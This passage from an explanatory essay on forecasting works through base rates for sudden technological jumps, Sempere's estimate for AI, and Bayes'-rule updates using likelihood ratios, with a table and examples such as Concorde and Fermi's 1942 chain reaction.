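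- 8% of a general list, if only large and well-documented jumps count;
- 24% of the same list, on Sempere's own judgement of what was big;
- 32% of the trends AI Impacts had studied;
- about 43% of the seven technologies that both had examined and Sempere had thought promising.

The commenter suggested that broad fields such as robotics might be a better comparison for AI than narrow products such as condoms, since a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. Sempere checked and found that the broad categories had more medium-sized jumps, but the rate of big jumps, which was the number under discussion, was 24% for both.

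Narrow classes are also small. If two of the five most similar past forecasts came true, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. A forecaster can therefore avoid a mixed class only by discarding most of the data.

The better procedure is to start with the base rate for the broad class, then adjust it for cost trends, physical limits and political support. The forecaster then has to state how much each one changes the estimate. This makes cheating harder, because everyone starts from the same rate and critics can challenge each adjustment separately.

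### From 5% to even odds

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, as the chess example did. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The updated odds are these odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence turns up for forecasts that come true as for forecasts that fail.

As an invented example, suppose a working prototype existed for 80% of the outlandish forecasts that came true and 20% of those that failed. A prototype then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, or a probability of about 17%.

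| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

Raising a 5% base rate to even odds takes evidence that is 19 times as common among successful forecasts as among failed ones, such as evidence that turns up for 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Few kinds of evidence are that good. Convair's flying car and Concorde both flew, so prototypes are fairly common among the failures. The forecaster's confidence is almost no evidence, since so many people who were wrong sounded sure. Sounding absurd should not lower a forecast's estimate further, because the 5% base rate already allows for it.

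Several weaker pieces of evidence can together make a forecast much more likely. If a prototype has a likelihood ratio of 4, a steady fall in costs 3 and a committed buyer 2, their combined ratio is 24, which raises a probability of 5% to about 56%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence is new information. Falling costs attract buyers, so a forecaster who already knows about the costs learns less from hearing about the buyer. If the buyer adds nothing, the combined ratio is 12 and the probability is about 39%.

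Sempere started with a chance of about 10% that a technology would ever make a large and well-documented jump, and raised it to 30% for AI. This revision is modest, though it may sound large, because it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said that he drew on his forecasting experience and wasn't making the adjustment "in a principled way", and that more thought might change the figure substantially.

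Uncertainty about the base rate makes the final probability uncertain too. A forecaster who starts at 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach even odds, while one who starts at 10% needs a ratio of only 9. Evidence with a ratio of 19 would raise the 2% forecast to 28% and the 10% forecast to 68%. For a forecast that goes only a step beyond the trend and starts at 34%, a ratio of 2 is enough to reach even odds.

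Strong evidence also has to bear on the right claim. When Fermi's team started a chain reaction in 1942, anyone who doubted that people could release useful amounts of atomic energy should have changed their mind almost completely. But the experiment was little evidence that homes would one day have unmetered electricity, because it did not make power lines or generators any cheaper.
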